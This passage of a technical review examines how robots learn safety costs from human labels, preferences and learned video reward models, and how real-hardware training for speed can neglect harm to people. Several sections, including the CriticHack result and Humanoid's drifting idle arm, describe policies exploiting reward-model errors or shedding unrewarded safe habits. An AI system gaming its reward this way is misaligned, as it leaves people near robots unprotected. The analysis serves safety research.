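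In eight simulated tasks with a true cost limit of 25, Low and colleagues' method kept the average cost under the limit every time, and RLSF did so in seven. Their method needed fewer labelled runs than RLSF in six of the eight, but RLSF, which had the advantage of being given the limit, reached a lower cost in five. In the Walker2d task, RLSF also earned more reward at a lower cost (0.3 against 24.1), but it used more labelled runs (15,227 against 5,735). With only 1,000 labelled runs, Low and colleagues' method still met the limit on average in all 12 tasks they tried, but its Walker2d reward fell by a quarter.

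They also ran a small test in which a human rater judged whether a simulated running robot fell over within 150 steps. With 100 labelled runs for each training run, their method avoided falls more often than RLSF. The test was not demanding, because a fall is easy to see and endangers the robot rather than a bystander. The method also assumes that nothing later in a run can undo a violation. This assumption fits injury better than discomfort, which may pass once the robot backs away.

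An emergency stop supplies a similar label without anyone filling in a form. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) uses recorded runs, some of which a safety monitor halted. The recordings mark only the last moment of each halted run. The method spreads that label back over the earlier steps as estimated costs, then trains a policy on the recordings alone.

### Comparing two runs instead of judging one

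A rater can also watch two runs and choose the safer. The standard way to learn from such preferences is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring run 1 to run 2 depends on the difference in their total costs, $C_1$ and $C_2$:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(C_2 - C_1)}}$$

This model ranks runs well but estimates poorly how bad the worst ones are. Suppose three contacts have forces of 5, 20 and 200 newtons, and raters always prefer the gentler of any two. They would make the same choices if the forces were 5, 20 and 25 newtons. The average force is 75 newtons in the first case and about 17 in the second, so the first set would fail a limit of 50 newtons on the average and the second would pass.

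Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) argue in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* that using the Bradley–Terry model to infer costs from human preferences systematically underestimates risk. A robot that has hit one obstacle is often badly placed to avoid the next, so a few runs have very high costs. The model tends to infer a symmetrical distribution of costs without this long tail. Their method combines preferences with safe-or-unsafe labels and adds a margin that pushes the predicted cost of unsafe runs further above the limit. During later training, the software adjusts the margin until the predicted share of unsafe runs matches the share in the labels.

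| How the robot got its safety cost | Goal: return | Goal: collisions (limit 20) | Button: return | Button: collisions (limit 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cost known | 23.5 | 20.7 | 9.0 | 38.3 |
| Preferences and labels, with margin | 23.4 | 18.5 | 8.7 | 37.5 |
| Standard Bradley–Terry model | 24.3 | 27.0 | 9.0 | 50.8 |
| RLSF | 5.8 | 8.2 | −2.0 | 4.3 |

The standard model broke both limits, while RLSF was so cautious that it hardly did the tasks. Li and colleagues attribute this caution to the overestimated costs that come from labelling segments. Chirra and colleagues had avoided this overestimation in their obstacle tasks by labelling every step. A program answered each method's 20,000 queries without error, and the collisions were with obstacles in simulation. The margin also needs careful tuning, since doubling it from its best value made the policy overcautious.

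Preferences also mix safety with everything else that raters care about. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) consider raters who want different things from a robot but all dislike unsafe behaviour. They prove that a single reward model will rank every safe run above every unsafe one if each rater's penalty for a violation exceeds $2L$ times the largest reward per step, where $L$ is the number of steps. In a 100-step task worth up to 1 point per step, the penalty must exceed 200, so no gain in the task could make up for one violation. The proof does not apply if some raters would accept an occasional hard knock for quicker handovers.

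Even when the learned reward does apply, it also reflects raters' preferences about things other than safety. In one test, most raters wanted a simulated robot to stand still rather than run, and they supplied ten times as many comparisons as the rest. The resulting reward model gave higher rewards to safe runs but also overvalued standing still. Adding such a model to the reward for a new task can pull the robot away from its goal, and the result depends heavily on how much weight the model is given. Lin and Brown instead use the preferences to train a set of skills, all of them fairly safe, and let a second policy combine these using the task reward alone. In simulation, this greatly reduced safety costs and was less affected by an unbalanced set of raters.

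### Choosing the form of the question

Ratings and corrections give other kinds of information, and each format has a particular weakness as a record of danger.

| Format | What the person supplies | Weakness as a safety label |
|---|---|---|
| Binary label | Safe or unsafe, for a step, segment or run | A scratch and a fracture look the same |
| Rating | A number for how good or bad the behaviour was | People use the scale inconsistently |
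| Preference | The better of two behaviours | One wins even if both are dangerous |
| Correction | A better action at that moment | Someone has to supervise constantly |

Chirra and colleagues chose binary labels because people find them more intuitive than numerical ratings and use them more consistently. They also specified when to label a segment unsafe, since raters might otherwise disagree about how many bad moments make it so. A looser instruction changes what the label means. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) models a thumbs-up or thumbs-down as depending on the segment's total reward. Under that model, a long stretch of good work can outweigh a brief hard contact, which is acceptable for judging task performance but dangerous for judging safety.

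Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, let the software choose both where to ask and in what form. Their subject is side effects, such as a robot breaking a vase on the way to its goal. The software groups similar states and draws more questions from groups where recent answers differed most from its predictions. It then picks the format $f$ with the highest score:

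$$\frac{\psi_f}{V_f\,C_f} + \sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n_f + \epsilon}}$$

Here $\psi_f$ is the probability that the person answers in that format, $C_f is the effort of answering, and $V_f$ is the mismatch between the answers and the model that remains after training on them. The second term favours formats that the software has seldom used, where $t$ is the number of rounds and $n_f$ is the number of answers received in that format. The constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

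In four simulated tasks, this approach avoided side effects at least as well as the alternatives. In a navigation task where the robot could damage grass, it raised the average cost of the journey from 36 to 49, close to the 51 for a robot that knew all the penalties in advance.

Among single feedback formats, corrections needed the fewest answers. Approving or rejecting individual actions took many more, and ranking did poorly unless combined with corrections. The ranking rules help explain this. When both actions were safe or both were unsafe, the simulated person picked one at random, and the software labeled that one acceptable and the other unacceptable. A rater near a real robot would need a way to reject both actions.

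Anand and Saisubramanian assume that people answer immediately and accurately, and that the software is given how likely a person is to answer in each format and how much effort that takes. They simulated the answers, except in a video game, where they used recordings of human play and eye movements. They also keep $\psi_f$, the probability of an answer in format $f$, fixed. A worker with both hands full may be unable to answer in the most informative format, and $\psi_f$ would have to change from moment to moment to reflect that.

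### Labelling behaviour that has not happened

A rater who judges real runs can label a dangerous act only after the robot has done it. RLSF makes this problem worse in one respect. Chirra and colleagues point out that if the learned cost of a region is too high, the policy avoids it and never collects the labels that would correct the error. If the cost is too low, the policy enters the region and collects those labels, but near people, the robot could hurt someone in the process.

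DeepMind's *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (2019) describes a way to ask first. Its method, ReQueST, trains a model of how the world responds to actions, using random movements or safe demonstrations. The software uses this model to generate imagined behaviour of four kinds:

- behaviour on which several reward models disagree most, where a label is most informative
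- behaviour with the highest predicted reward, which can expose reward gaming
- behaviour with the lowest predicted reward, which is likely to include unsafe states
- behaviour unlike anything labelled so far

A person labels each step, and a reward model trains on the labels. The robot starts work only when the person is satisfied with the model, and it plans each move by predicting the consequences. In tests with simulated users, the robot never crashed in a 2D navigation task with a trap that ordinary exploration would probably never have found.

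Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, repeated the method with paid contractors. The task was to collect apples in a simulated 3D arena, and in one version falling off the edge counted as unsafe. Twenty contractors explored the arena for 160 hours to provide data for the world model. Labelling took another 10 hours, with one contractor in each of two rounds. They used a mouse to draw curves showing how good each moment was. Each curve took about 90 seconds to draw and covered 50 frames, less than a second of behaviour.

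Training this way involved between 3 and 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning, and contractors' mistakes while exploring caused most of the remaining falls. When Rahtz and colleagues removed the unsafe runs from the data and repeated the labelling, safety in the final test did not change significantly. The robot collected two of the three apples on average. The comparison method lost 1 point for each fall, and its training did not converge when the penalty was 5 or 10 points.

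Imagined behaviour is harder to use when the danger involves a person, because the world model would have to predict how someone flinches, leans in or pulls a hand away. DeepMind left scenes with other moving agents to future work. Raters also can't see some kinds of harm. A touch of 5 newtons and one of 100 may look almost the same in a short clip, so raters can't label them reliably from video alone. They can't report how it feels to stand in the robot's path either.

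### Who decides when to give a label

Coroiu and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center tested whether the timing of labels affects how well they reflect a person's sense of safety. They first reviewed the literature, searching one database for 2020 to 2025. They kept 20 of the 199 records, all studies in which real people gave feedback to a learning robot and the researchers measured effects on both the people and the robot.

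Eight of the 20 studies counted how many labels people gave, five measured satisfaction and five measured mental workload. Four looked at robot behaviour that affects safety, such as collisions. Their count of one study that measured perceived safety may be slightly low, because another of the 20 has "perceived safety" in its title, and they say elsewhere that it improved perceived safety. Half of the studies had fewer than 25 participants.

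Their own experiment took place in a virtual workshop. Participants sorted crates by colour for up to 15 minutes while a humanoid robot brought and removed the crates, crossing the paths of two other robots. In a pop-up, participants gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for whether the robot had kept "sufficient distance to other actors". One group opened the pop-up whenever they wanted, while the other saw it after every third crate the robot took to the conveyor belt.

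| | Chose when to answer | Answered when prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 23 | 21 |
| Labels per person | 5.24 | 9.22 |
| Positive labels | 78% | 93% |
| Negative labels per person, approximately | 1.2 | 0.6 |

The last row is the product of the averages above it. People who chose when to label gave fewer labels than people who were prompted, but about twice as many warnings, which matter most for a safety cost. Prompting produced more labels without noticeably increasing mental workload.

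After the session, participants filled in a questionnaire on how safe they had felt. A statistical model then related each person's score to the log-odds of a thumbs-up. The slope was 0.07 in the prompted group, which is close to zero, and 1.0 higher in the group that chose when to answer, with a 95% credible interval of 0.13 to 1.9 for the difference. Each extra unit of the normalised score therefore multiplied the odds of a thumbs-up by about 1.07 for people who were prompted and 2.9 for people who chose when to answer. The interval is wide, so the true difference could be anything from slight to very large.

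Among people who could choose when to answer, those who felt less safe over the whole session gave a larger share of thumbs-downs. A single questionnaire at the end can't show whether they pressed the button at the right moments, which matters for assigning a cost to particular steps.

The evidence on physical risk is weaker. Coroiu and colleagues measured threat as the inverse of time to collision, so two seconds from a collision counts as 0.5, and took the highest value in the five seconds before each label. Their estimates don't support their suggestion that feedback people choose to give is more sensitive to safety violations than prompted feedback. If anything, the labels people chose to give followed the measured threat less closely. In the prompted group, a thumbs-up became slightly less likely as the threat to the person rose, with a slope of −0.11. The slope for the other group was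 0.16 higher (interval −0.01 to 0.35), or about +0.05, which is nearly flat.

The study's design may have hidden some of the danger. Robots stopped automatically when they came within a metre of anyone, so participants could reasonably regard every distance as sufficient, even one that made them uneasy. The prompts also arrived just after the robot completed a delivery, which may have encouraged approval. Coroiu and colleagues acknowledge both problems. The question asked about the robot's distance to other robots as well as to the participant. The participants came from the institute's own two sites.

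Four more people completed the session but gave no feedback, and the analysis excludes them. A robot that relies on volunteered labels would have to interpret such silence, which could mean that the person felt safe or was too busy to reach for the button. Counting silence as approval would lower the safety penalty when people are busiest. The experiment also trained no policy, so it does not show whether a robot that learned from the chosen labels would keep a better distance.

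### Speed, comfort and the feeling of safety

A robot trained on labels that reflect how people feel will learn to produce that feeling, which may require different motion from reducing physical risk. *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human–Robot Interaction* (2026) tested how people in a manufacturing setting reacted to a robot that either slowed down or sped up while avoiding a person. Participants rated the robot as more hesitant, weaker, more fragile and rougher when it slowed down. The differences were small, at about 0.3 points on the scale from confident to hesitant, and participants' workload was about the same in both cases.

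A reward based on these impressions would favour speeding up, even though slowing down reduces the force of any impact. Similarly, some participants in Jafari and colleagues' corridor study took the robot's near-stops for hesitation. Neither result means that people prefer fast robots in general, because a smooth, early slowdown may look quite different from a late one. The ratings also describe the robot's manner, and someone can find a robot hesitant and still feel safe beside it.

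A robot's success also affects how safe people feel. Pandey and colleagues found that people felt safer when they were calm, when they could predict the robot, and when it completed its task consistently. A reward that adds perceived safety to a success bonus would therefore count some of the success twice. A robot could earn a good safety score partly for its competence, even if it passed too close to people.

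In the same study, average perceived safety stayed stable over repeated trials as people got used to the robot, which is encouraging for its use as a training signal. But participants fell into distinct groups with different perceptions, so a policy trained on the average could suit neither relaxed nor wary people. Training on the more cautious group's labels would protect that group but make the robot somewhat slower for everyone. With either choice, a designer would still need limits on force and distance that high safety ratings cannot loosen.

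## Whether learned reward models notice unsafe behaviour

Because people can rarely label every attempt a robot makes in training, many developers now train a reward model to score video of the attempts.

Most recent reward models start from a *vision-language model*, a network that answers questions about images and text. The developer trains it on thousands of videos from robots' cameras, each paired with the written instruction and the correct score, until it can predict the score of a new video. Some reward models estimate progress at every frame, from 0 at the start to 1 when the task is done. Others estimate the probability that the robot has succeeded, or compare two runs and estimate which followed the instruction better. Whether any of these outputs reflects danger depends largely on how the training videos were labelled.

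### Making failures out of successes

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained two models that give a whole video one score from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means the final state shows no change relevant to the goal, and 5 means it meets every requirement. They chose this scale after a simulation test in which policies learned faster from a learned progress score than from a learned yes-or-no verdict.

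Public collections of robot videos consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so Lee and colleagues created failures by keeping the videos and changing the instructions. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is a success if the instruction is to put the pepper in the pot, a partial success if it is to put the pepper on a shelf, and a complete failure if it is to clean the pot. Language models wrote the new instructions and checked the scores. The team also cut some successful videos off before the robot had finished. They added about 9,300 runs from RoboArena, a project in which people score policies on real robots, for a total of 54,135 examples. People checked all 2,831 examples in the test set.

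On that test set, the larger RoboReward model was off by 0.665 points on average, the smallest error of 22 models. GPT-5 mini came second at 0.691, and the worst model was off by 1.607. Lee and colleagues then used three sources of reward to train a real robot arm on two tasks, moving a toy monkey onto a towel and opening a drawer.

| Source of reward | Average error in score | Success with monkey | Success with drawer |
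|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 50% | 80% |
| Person | – | 75% | 90% |

Each success rate comes from 20 attempts, so 50% and 75% differ by only five attempts. The gap between the two models is larger. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google robotics model, gave 5 out of 5 to a run in which the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed shut. Lee and colleagues reported success rates for these policies, but not contact forces, collisions or completion times.

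The labels do not cover safety or speed either. The scoring guide's rule is to "judge only the final state without time limits", so a robot that knocks someone's arm aside or takes a minute to put the monkey on the towel still meets the definition of a 5. Every demonstration received a 5 automatically. The RoboArena runs, about a sixth of the training set, are a possible exception because a rater may have deducted points for rough handling, but the model cannot distinguish those deductions from deductions for unfinished work.

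The language model that checked the labels received one frame per second. Mulkana and colleagues limited their arm to 0.8 metres per second, and at that speed a gripper moves 80 centimetres between frames.

### Adding comparisons between runs

In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a model on more than a million runs, including many failures. For a demonstration with $T$ frames, the progress label at frame $t$ is simply

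$$p_t = \frac{t}{T}$$

The halfway frame gets 0.5 whatever happens in it. The success label is 0 until the last frame, where it becomes 1. Failed runs have no such per-frame labels because their progress can rise and fall, so the team used these runs in comparisons.

Training reduces two main losses, which measure how wrong the model's predictions are:

$$L_{\text{prog}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{10} q_{t,i}\log \hat p_{t,i}, \qquad L_{\text{pref}} = -\log P(\text{better run})$$

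For the first loss, the model divides progress into ten levels and gives each a probability $\hat p_{t,i}$. The target $q_{t,i}$ splits the correct progress value between the two nearest levels. The second loss is small when the model gives the better run a high probability. For example, a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, while 0.1 gives 2.30. Another term trains the success output.

The comparisons are of three kinds. The first ranks a successful run above a failed one, or a run with more progress above one with less. The second ranks a run that matches the instruction above a run of a different task. The third ranks a video played forwards above the same video with a stretch played in reverse, which imitates a robot undoing its work.

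None of these rules identifies a run that succeeds but endangers someone. Two successful demonstrations both end with a progress of 1, so the first rule does not favour a gentle one over a rough one. Speed does not affect the comparison either, because the model always compares eight frames from each run to avoid treating length as a sign of quality. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues acknowledge that Robometer has no access to contact forces and that they did not train it to predict safety-critical states. They suggest adding a separate safety output once labels are available.

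Comparisons greatly improved the model's ability to tell good runs from bad. The table shows results on scenes that were new to the model. Three of the six kinds of robot in those scenes, counting human hands as one kind, were also new to it. A ranking score of 1 means the model put failed, partly successful and successful runs in the right order, and 0 means its order was unrelated to the right one.

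| Training labels | Correlation of progress with time | Ranking of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Progress and comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Progress and comparisons, with failed runs | 0.94 | 0.64 |

Researchers often report the measure in the middle column for such models, but it hardly changed while the ranking score doubled. A model can therefore do well on it without being very good at recognising failure.

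Better ranking seems to have helped policies learn. After about 45 minutes of training on a real arm, success at putting a bowl on a table rose from 20% to 85% with rewards from Robometer and to 55% with rewards from the smaller RoboReward model. On a two-stage task, putting corn in a pot and then the lid on, success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues report that the robot also learned to avoid the collisions the starting policy had caused, but they give no collision rates. Those collisions presumably interfered with the task, in which case a reward for success would discourage them even without a safety label.

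### What a fast, careless success scores

Suppose one robot gently hands a person a tool in 20 steps, while another does it in 10 but strikes the person's knuckles on the way. If a model scores progress as rising evenly from 0 to 1 in both runs, the reward each run earns depends on how the designer uses that score.

| Reward | Gentle, 20 steps | Careless, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Final score only | 1 | 1 |
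| Each increase in the score, with γ = 0.99 | 0.910 | 0.956 |
| The score itself at every step, undiscounted | 10.5 | 5.5 |

The second reward gives the careless run a higher total because it is faster. The third gives the gentle run a higher total, but only because it lasts longer, and a robot that wasted time would score higher still. The blow changes none of these totals unless it makes the video look less like progress.

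Reward models often miss even visible setbacks to the task itself. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models and ways of querying them on 1,117 videos of real robots. They marked each moment when the robot lost progress, such as by dropping an object or knocking over a shelf. The smaller RoboReward model detected 4% of these losses and Robometer 26%. GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose model, detected 36% when it compared pairs of frames, but two thirds of the losses it reported were false alarms. When elapsed time and the state of the task diverged, most models' outputs followed elapsed time more closely.

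The models did worst when the robot carried an object to the wrong place, because this looks like progress. A policy can learn to exploit this kind of error. *CriticHack* (2026) found that training against Robometer increased wrong-object failures about as much as it increased successes.

Liang, Lin and colleagues also found that none of the models could report an inadequate camera view. When no camera showed the task, most models that compared pairs of frames still reported progress. A gripper that hides a person's palm from the camera creates a similar problem for a safety judgement. The benchmark has no safety labels, so a collision that leaves the task intact does not count as a loss.

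### The case for data on bad behaviour

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue in *Position* that reward models are too optimistic because their training data contains few examples of robots behaving badly. Real robots produce data slowly, failures can break them, and researchers often discard failed runs because they want good examples for robots to imitate. A model trained on the remaining runs learns the signs that usually accompany success, such as a hand reaching a lid, but has few examples from which to learn which details make a run unacceptable.

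One test compared how three reward models and people ordered pairs of RoboArena runs of the same task, using scores from 0 to 100 that people had given the runs. Random guessing would match the human order half the time. The models agreed with people on 72% to 77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects. Agreement fell to the low or mid 60s for pouring or turning objects, and to between 52% and 62% for using tools.

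In a separate example, Tian and colleagues told a two-handed robot to lift a lid and put it down without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models still gave high rewards. These models can therefore give high rewards even when a robot breaks a safety rule stated in the instruction.

The team then tried to correct one of the models, a version of GPT-5 prompted to score video frames. Its prompt already included an instruction to give low rewards for unsafe behaviour. Adding written descriptions of how robots commonly fail at each task made little difference. Adding videos of those failures improved agreement by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and pushing, where the failures were easy to see, but did not help with tool use. Adding a reward for each frame of a bad run improved agreement by about 10% even on tool use and pouring.

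The model generated those frame-by-frame rewards itself. The team asked it to score pairs of runs ten times, kept a set of scores that agreed with the human preference, and used the scores for the worse run as the example. This selects for the right order between two runs, but it doesn't ensure that the reward falls at the moment of the mistake. The examples also came from the same tasks as the test, so the improvement might be smaller on a task without recorded failures.

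The results are stronger evidence about bad behaviour in general than about danger, because the human scores combine unfinished work, clumsy handling and unsafe contact. A model could agree more closely with those scores by recognising missed grasps, without getting better at recognising hazards.

Tian and colleagues consider the objection that reward models are limited by a lack of sensors rather than a lack of examples. They reply that people judged these runs correctly from the same videos, without feeling any forces. This answers the objection for a lid that visibly hits a bowl, but not for the force of contact with a person, which raters cannot judge reliably from video either.

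Another option is to write the safety rule down and check it directly. Tian and colleagues think such rules are hard to extend to everything that can go wrong in an open environment, and expect the rules to complement learned rewards. For robots near people, a force or distance limit covers some of the most serious dangers without training data. A learned model would be more useful for hazards that nobody has managed to write as a rule.

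### Staged, edited and simulated danger

Collecting real examples of those hazards would endanger people. Tian and colleagues mainly ask laboratories and companies to stop discarding records of the failures that already occur in testing and daily use, though they also consider deliberate tests under controlled conditions. Those records would include many minor failures, such as dropped cups, but few injuries if the robots are reasonably safe, and companies may be reluctant to publish records of injuries.

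Editing successful videos is easy, but it does not produce examples of danger, because a new instruction or an earlier ending leaves the robot's safe motion unchanged. Even for ordinary failures, the benefit may be narrow. When Lee and colleagues left out all their edited examples, the smaller model's average error on the full test set rose from 0.845 to 1.450. On the RoboArena part, where the failures were natural, the error was 0.797 without the edited examples and 0.806 with them. Most of the improvement was therefore on test videos edited in the same way as the training videos. Liang, Lin and colleagues point out a similar weakness in reversed video, which does not reproduce the way a dropped object really falls.

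*FailureGen* (2026) uses a video model to create new examples of failures by transferring the motion from a recorded failure into other scenes. In a preliminary test, a detector trained on real and generated failures found 33 of 36 failures, compared with 28 when trained on real ones alone. The method needs a recorded failure to copy, so it cannot provide the first example of a rare failure.

In simulation, researchers can stage runs in which a robot completes its task unsafely. *SafeStage* (2026) calls this an *unsafe success*, and reward models have no label for it. In *SafeCasa*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) labelled success and safety separately in simulated kitchen tasks, so a dropped object that landed in the right place counted as an unsafe success. They made the gripper open too early or hold an object badly, put obstacles in its path, and had people steer it into objects. They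 produced 1,115 runs, some safe and some unsafe, and set aside another 249 from a trained policy whose mistakes they had not staged.

Before any training on this data, Qwen3-VL-8B labelled every run safe. RoboReward's larger model was built on Qwen3-VL-8B, and Robometer was built on a smaller version that did almost as badly. Kim and colleagues did not test either reward model. The reward models' later training may have changed this, but it included no safety labels.

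After training on the staged runs, Qwen3-VL-8B did much better. The published scores imply these counts:

| Test runs | Unsafe runs detected | Safe runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Staged | 39 of 64 | 11 of 76 |
| From a trained policy | 42 of 83 | 22 of 166 |

Training on staged danger therefore helped the model recognise unstaged mistakes, although it still missed about half of them. The test was also easier than real use, because the researchers chose frames from unsafe runs around the moment when the danger began. In real use, a reward model would have to find that moment itself. The hazards were drops and collisions with objects, and no run involved a person.

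False alarms become a serious problem when danger is rare. A third of the policy's runs were unsafe, but if only one in 1,000 were, a model with the same error rates would wrongly flag about 130 safe runs and have roughly an even chance of catching the unsafe one. Penalising the flagged runs would almost entirely punish safe behaviour, and the robot would learn to avoid whatever triggered the false alarms.

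Accurate labels can improve a policy, at least in simulation. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) used safety rules with numerical limits to label runs, then trained a policy to prefer the safer ones. The share of safe runs rose from 85.0% to 90.8%. *Trusting Imagined Futures* (2026) scores each run separately for progress and safety, and bases the safety score on signs such as abnormal contact and abrupt movement. A fast, careless success can then score high on progress and low on safety, and a designer can set a minimum safety score that no amount of progress will offset.

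## Training robots on real hardware for success and speed

Several teams now run reinforcement learning on physical robots in factory and household tasks. Most use a yes-or-no success label from a sensor, a program or a person, rather than the learned reward models described in the previous section, and add some incentive to finish quickly. The teams report success and speed in detail, but they mostly treat safety as preventing damage to the robot, or leave it out.

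### Humanoid's training setup

The London company Humanoid announced its method, KinetIQ Ascend, around the end of June 2026, according to The Robot Report's *Humanoid says KinetIQ Ascend reinforcement learning approaches human-level dexterity* (2026). All the results come from the company's own tests, which covered three tasks: moving steel bearing rings from a bin to a conveyor, handing items from a cluttered tote to a person, and lifting a tote off a table with both arms. Humanoid first trained each policy to copy human operators, then trained it on the robot with reinforcement learning for three to five days.

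The reward outlined earlier has two terms:

$$R = r_{\text{success}} + \alpha\, r_{\text{error}}$$

The first term rewards success, and the second penalises recoverable errors with a weight of α. The reward has no term for speed, which depends on discounting, or for safety, which depends on early termination.

When the arm hits something, its controller first lets it give way, which softens the contact. Once a joint reaches the end of its travel, the arm can't give any further and the force passes into the robot's structure, so the robot also needs the force threshold at the wrist. When the force crosses that threshold, the robot stops and quickly pulls the arm back by replaying its recent commands in reverse, which Humanoid likens to a pain reflex.

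### Raising the speed in steps

The policy produces a sequence of target positions for the gripper, which the robot can play back at any rate. Faster playback speeds up the commanded motion, but the gripper takes just as long to close, and objects take just as long to fall and settle. At high rates, the arm starts to pull away before the gripper has closed.

Humanoid raised the frame rate in stages, which it calls a speed curriculum. The starting policy earned an average reward of about 0.8 at 60 frames per second. At 75 frames, the reward fell to about 0.4, then recovered as the policy learned the new timing. The reward fell and recovered again at 90 frames. When the company ran the starting policy directly at 90 frames, the policy performed too badly for training to fix reliably. Ordinary training explores only small random changes to the current motion, so a robot is unlikely to discover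 a much faster one by itself.

A robot that follows the same path 1.5 times as fast carries 2.25 times the kinetic energy. In the collision model described earlier, the peak force of a collision rises by half. The curriculum raises the speed only after the reward has recovered, but the reward does not measure how badly a collision would injure a person. A designer could add a second condition for each increase, such as a maximum rate of hard contacts.

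Humanoid also found that the reward can rise without any improvement in the policy. Throughout training, the company runs about 10% of episodes with a frozen copy of an earlier policy, usually the starting one. In one run the reward climbed from about 0.6 to 0.75, but the frozen policy's reward rose just as much, so something in the robot's surroundings must have made the task easier. The company measures all its reported gains against a frozen policy running over the same period. A safety measure needs this comparison too, because a better-arranged bin could reduce collisions without any learning.

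### What improved

| Task | Practice | Throughput | Success | Average duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving rings | About 5 days | 291 to 412 rings per hour | 60% to 67% of grasps | 27.2 to 19.5 s per cycle |
| Handing over bottles | About 3 days | Up 85% | 80% to 98% of episodes | Down 35% |
| Lifting totes | About 4 days | 122 to 279 totes per hour | 77.6% to 98.9% of episodes | 22.9 to 12.8 s |

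In the tote task, attempts per hour rose by a factor of 1.79 and the success rate by a factor of 1.27. Together these account for the whole gain in throughput, so most of the improvement came from speed. The ring robot moved about 2.2 rings per cycle both before and after training, so nearly all of its gain came from shorter cycles. Better grasping helped shorten the cycles, because retrying a failed grasp takes time.

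Some gains extended beyond what the robot had practised. The handover policy trained only on water bottles, but its throughput also rose by 40% with snack cans and 13% with small soft bags. In the ring task, Humanoid trained only the picking stage, and the robot still placed the rings correctly at the higher speed.

The company's target is 99.9% success. It argues that more robot time will be enough to get there, because its simulated policies reach 100% and the real training curve has so far followed the simulated one. That is an extrapolation, and the simulator may not reproduce the last failures. About 3,000 attempts without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%, and the tote robot could make them in 11 hours. Showing that it injures someone less than once in a million attempts would take more than a year of continuous work without an injury.

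### The arm that drifted

A problem in Humanoid's training shows how a policy can lose good behaviour that the reward does not cover. The network predicts two seconds of motion at a time, but the robot normally carries out only the first 200 milliseconds before switching to a new prediction. The robot keeps following the old prediction while the network computes the new one. So that the two join smoothly, the network receives the *prefix*, the part of the old motion that the robot will carry out during the computation, and must copy it at the start of the new prediction.

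The policy had learned to copy the prefix during imitation training. Reinforcement learning rewarded only the motion that the robot carried out, not the copied prefix, and the policy could gain reward in the short run by breaking the smooth join between the two. Its copies became less accurate. Each prefix comes from the previous prediction, so the errors carried over and grew. Joints that the task did not need, such as those of the idle arm or the torso, slowly drifted out of position. Eventually the robot's motion began to oscillate and training broke down.

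Humanoid fixed this by adding a term to the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

$$L = L_{\text{policy}} + \lambda_V L_{\text{value}} + \lambda_{\text{pref}} L_{\text{prefix}}$$

The policy loss trains the robot to earn more reward, and the value loss improves the estimate of future reward. The prefix loss measures the error in a prediction's copy of its prefix, and applies to every prediction regardless of the robot's reward. With the prefix loss, the idle arm stayed in place.

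A wandering idle arm could hit someone nearby even while the robot does its task well. The same process could erode other unrewarded habits, such as a wide path around a person that the policy copied from its operators. Such habits do not always decay. The ring robot kept its placing skill without practising it, and the handover robot still obeyed instructions about which arm to use. But neither skill limited the reward the robot could earn, whereas the smooth join did. A wide path around a person takes extra time, so a reward that favours speed would discourage it.

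### What the force threshold misses

The wrist sensor cannot detect a near miss, because a gripper that passes a centimetre from someone's face exerts no force on it. It also cannot measure a blow from the elbow or upper arm, which are on the other side of the wrist from the gripper. Contact below the threshold reduces the robot's reward only if it delays or spoils the task.

Humanoid chose the threshold to protect the robot, which handles heavy objects. The company writes that "collisions and large forces are routine" for it, but does not state the threshold's value. A limit that protects steel joints may be far above the 50 newtons that Mulkana and colleagues assumed as the discomfort threshold for a person's palm. The handover results do not include how hard the robot pressed against the person's hand.

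The company says that safety stops became less frequent over a training run, but gives no rate. Fewer stops per attempt would not necessarily mean fewer stops per hour, which is the rate that people who work beside the robot all day are exposed to. After training, the tote robot made about 281 attempts per hour instead of 157, so its stops per attempt would have to fall by 44% just to keep its stops per hour the same.

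### Labelling actions by the time they save

For π\*0.6, Amin and colleagues at the company Physical Intelligence use a reward that subtracts a point per step and a large extra amount for failure. Training a large model directly on such a reward is difficult, so they turn it into a label for each action.

They first train a second network, the *value function*, on recorded episodes. For episodes that succeed, it learns to predict the number of steps left until success, written as a negative number. For episodes that fail, it learns to predict a large negative value. The *advantage* of an action then compares what happened over the next $N$ steps with what the network expected:

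$$A_t = \sum_{i=t}^{t+N-1} r_i + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is what the robot observes at step $t$, and $V$ is the predicted value. Suppose the network predicts 1,000 more steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 920 more. The advantage is −50 − 920 + 1,000, or +30, because the robot is 30 steps ahead of the first prediction. If the second prediction is 980 instead, the advantage is −30.

Actions whose advantage exceeds a task-specific threshold get the text label "Advantage: positive", and the rest get "Advantage: negative". The model trains on all of them and learns which movements go with each label. When the robot works, its input includes the positive label, so the model produces the movements that go with it. This method achieved higher throughput at folding T-shirts and shorts than two established training methods that used the same data. One of those methods had a reasonable success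 rate but was much slower.

Suppose the robot saves 30 steps by pushing past someone's hand instead of waiting. If the rater still marks the episode as a success, the push gets a positive label, and the robot learns to repeat it. Amin and colleagues combined the raters' judgements of several aspects of quality into one success label, but the published task criteria do not mention contact with people.

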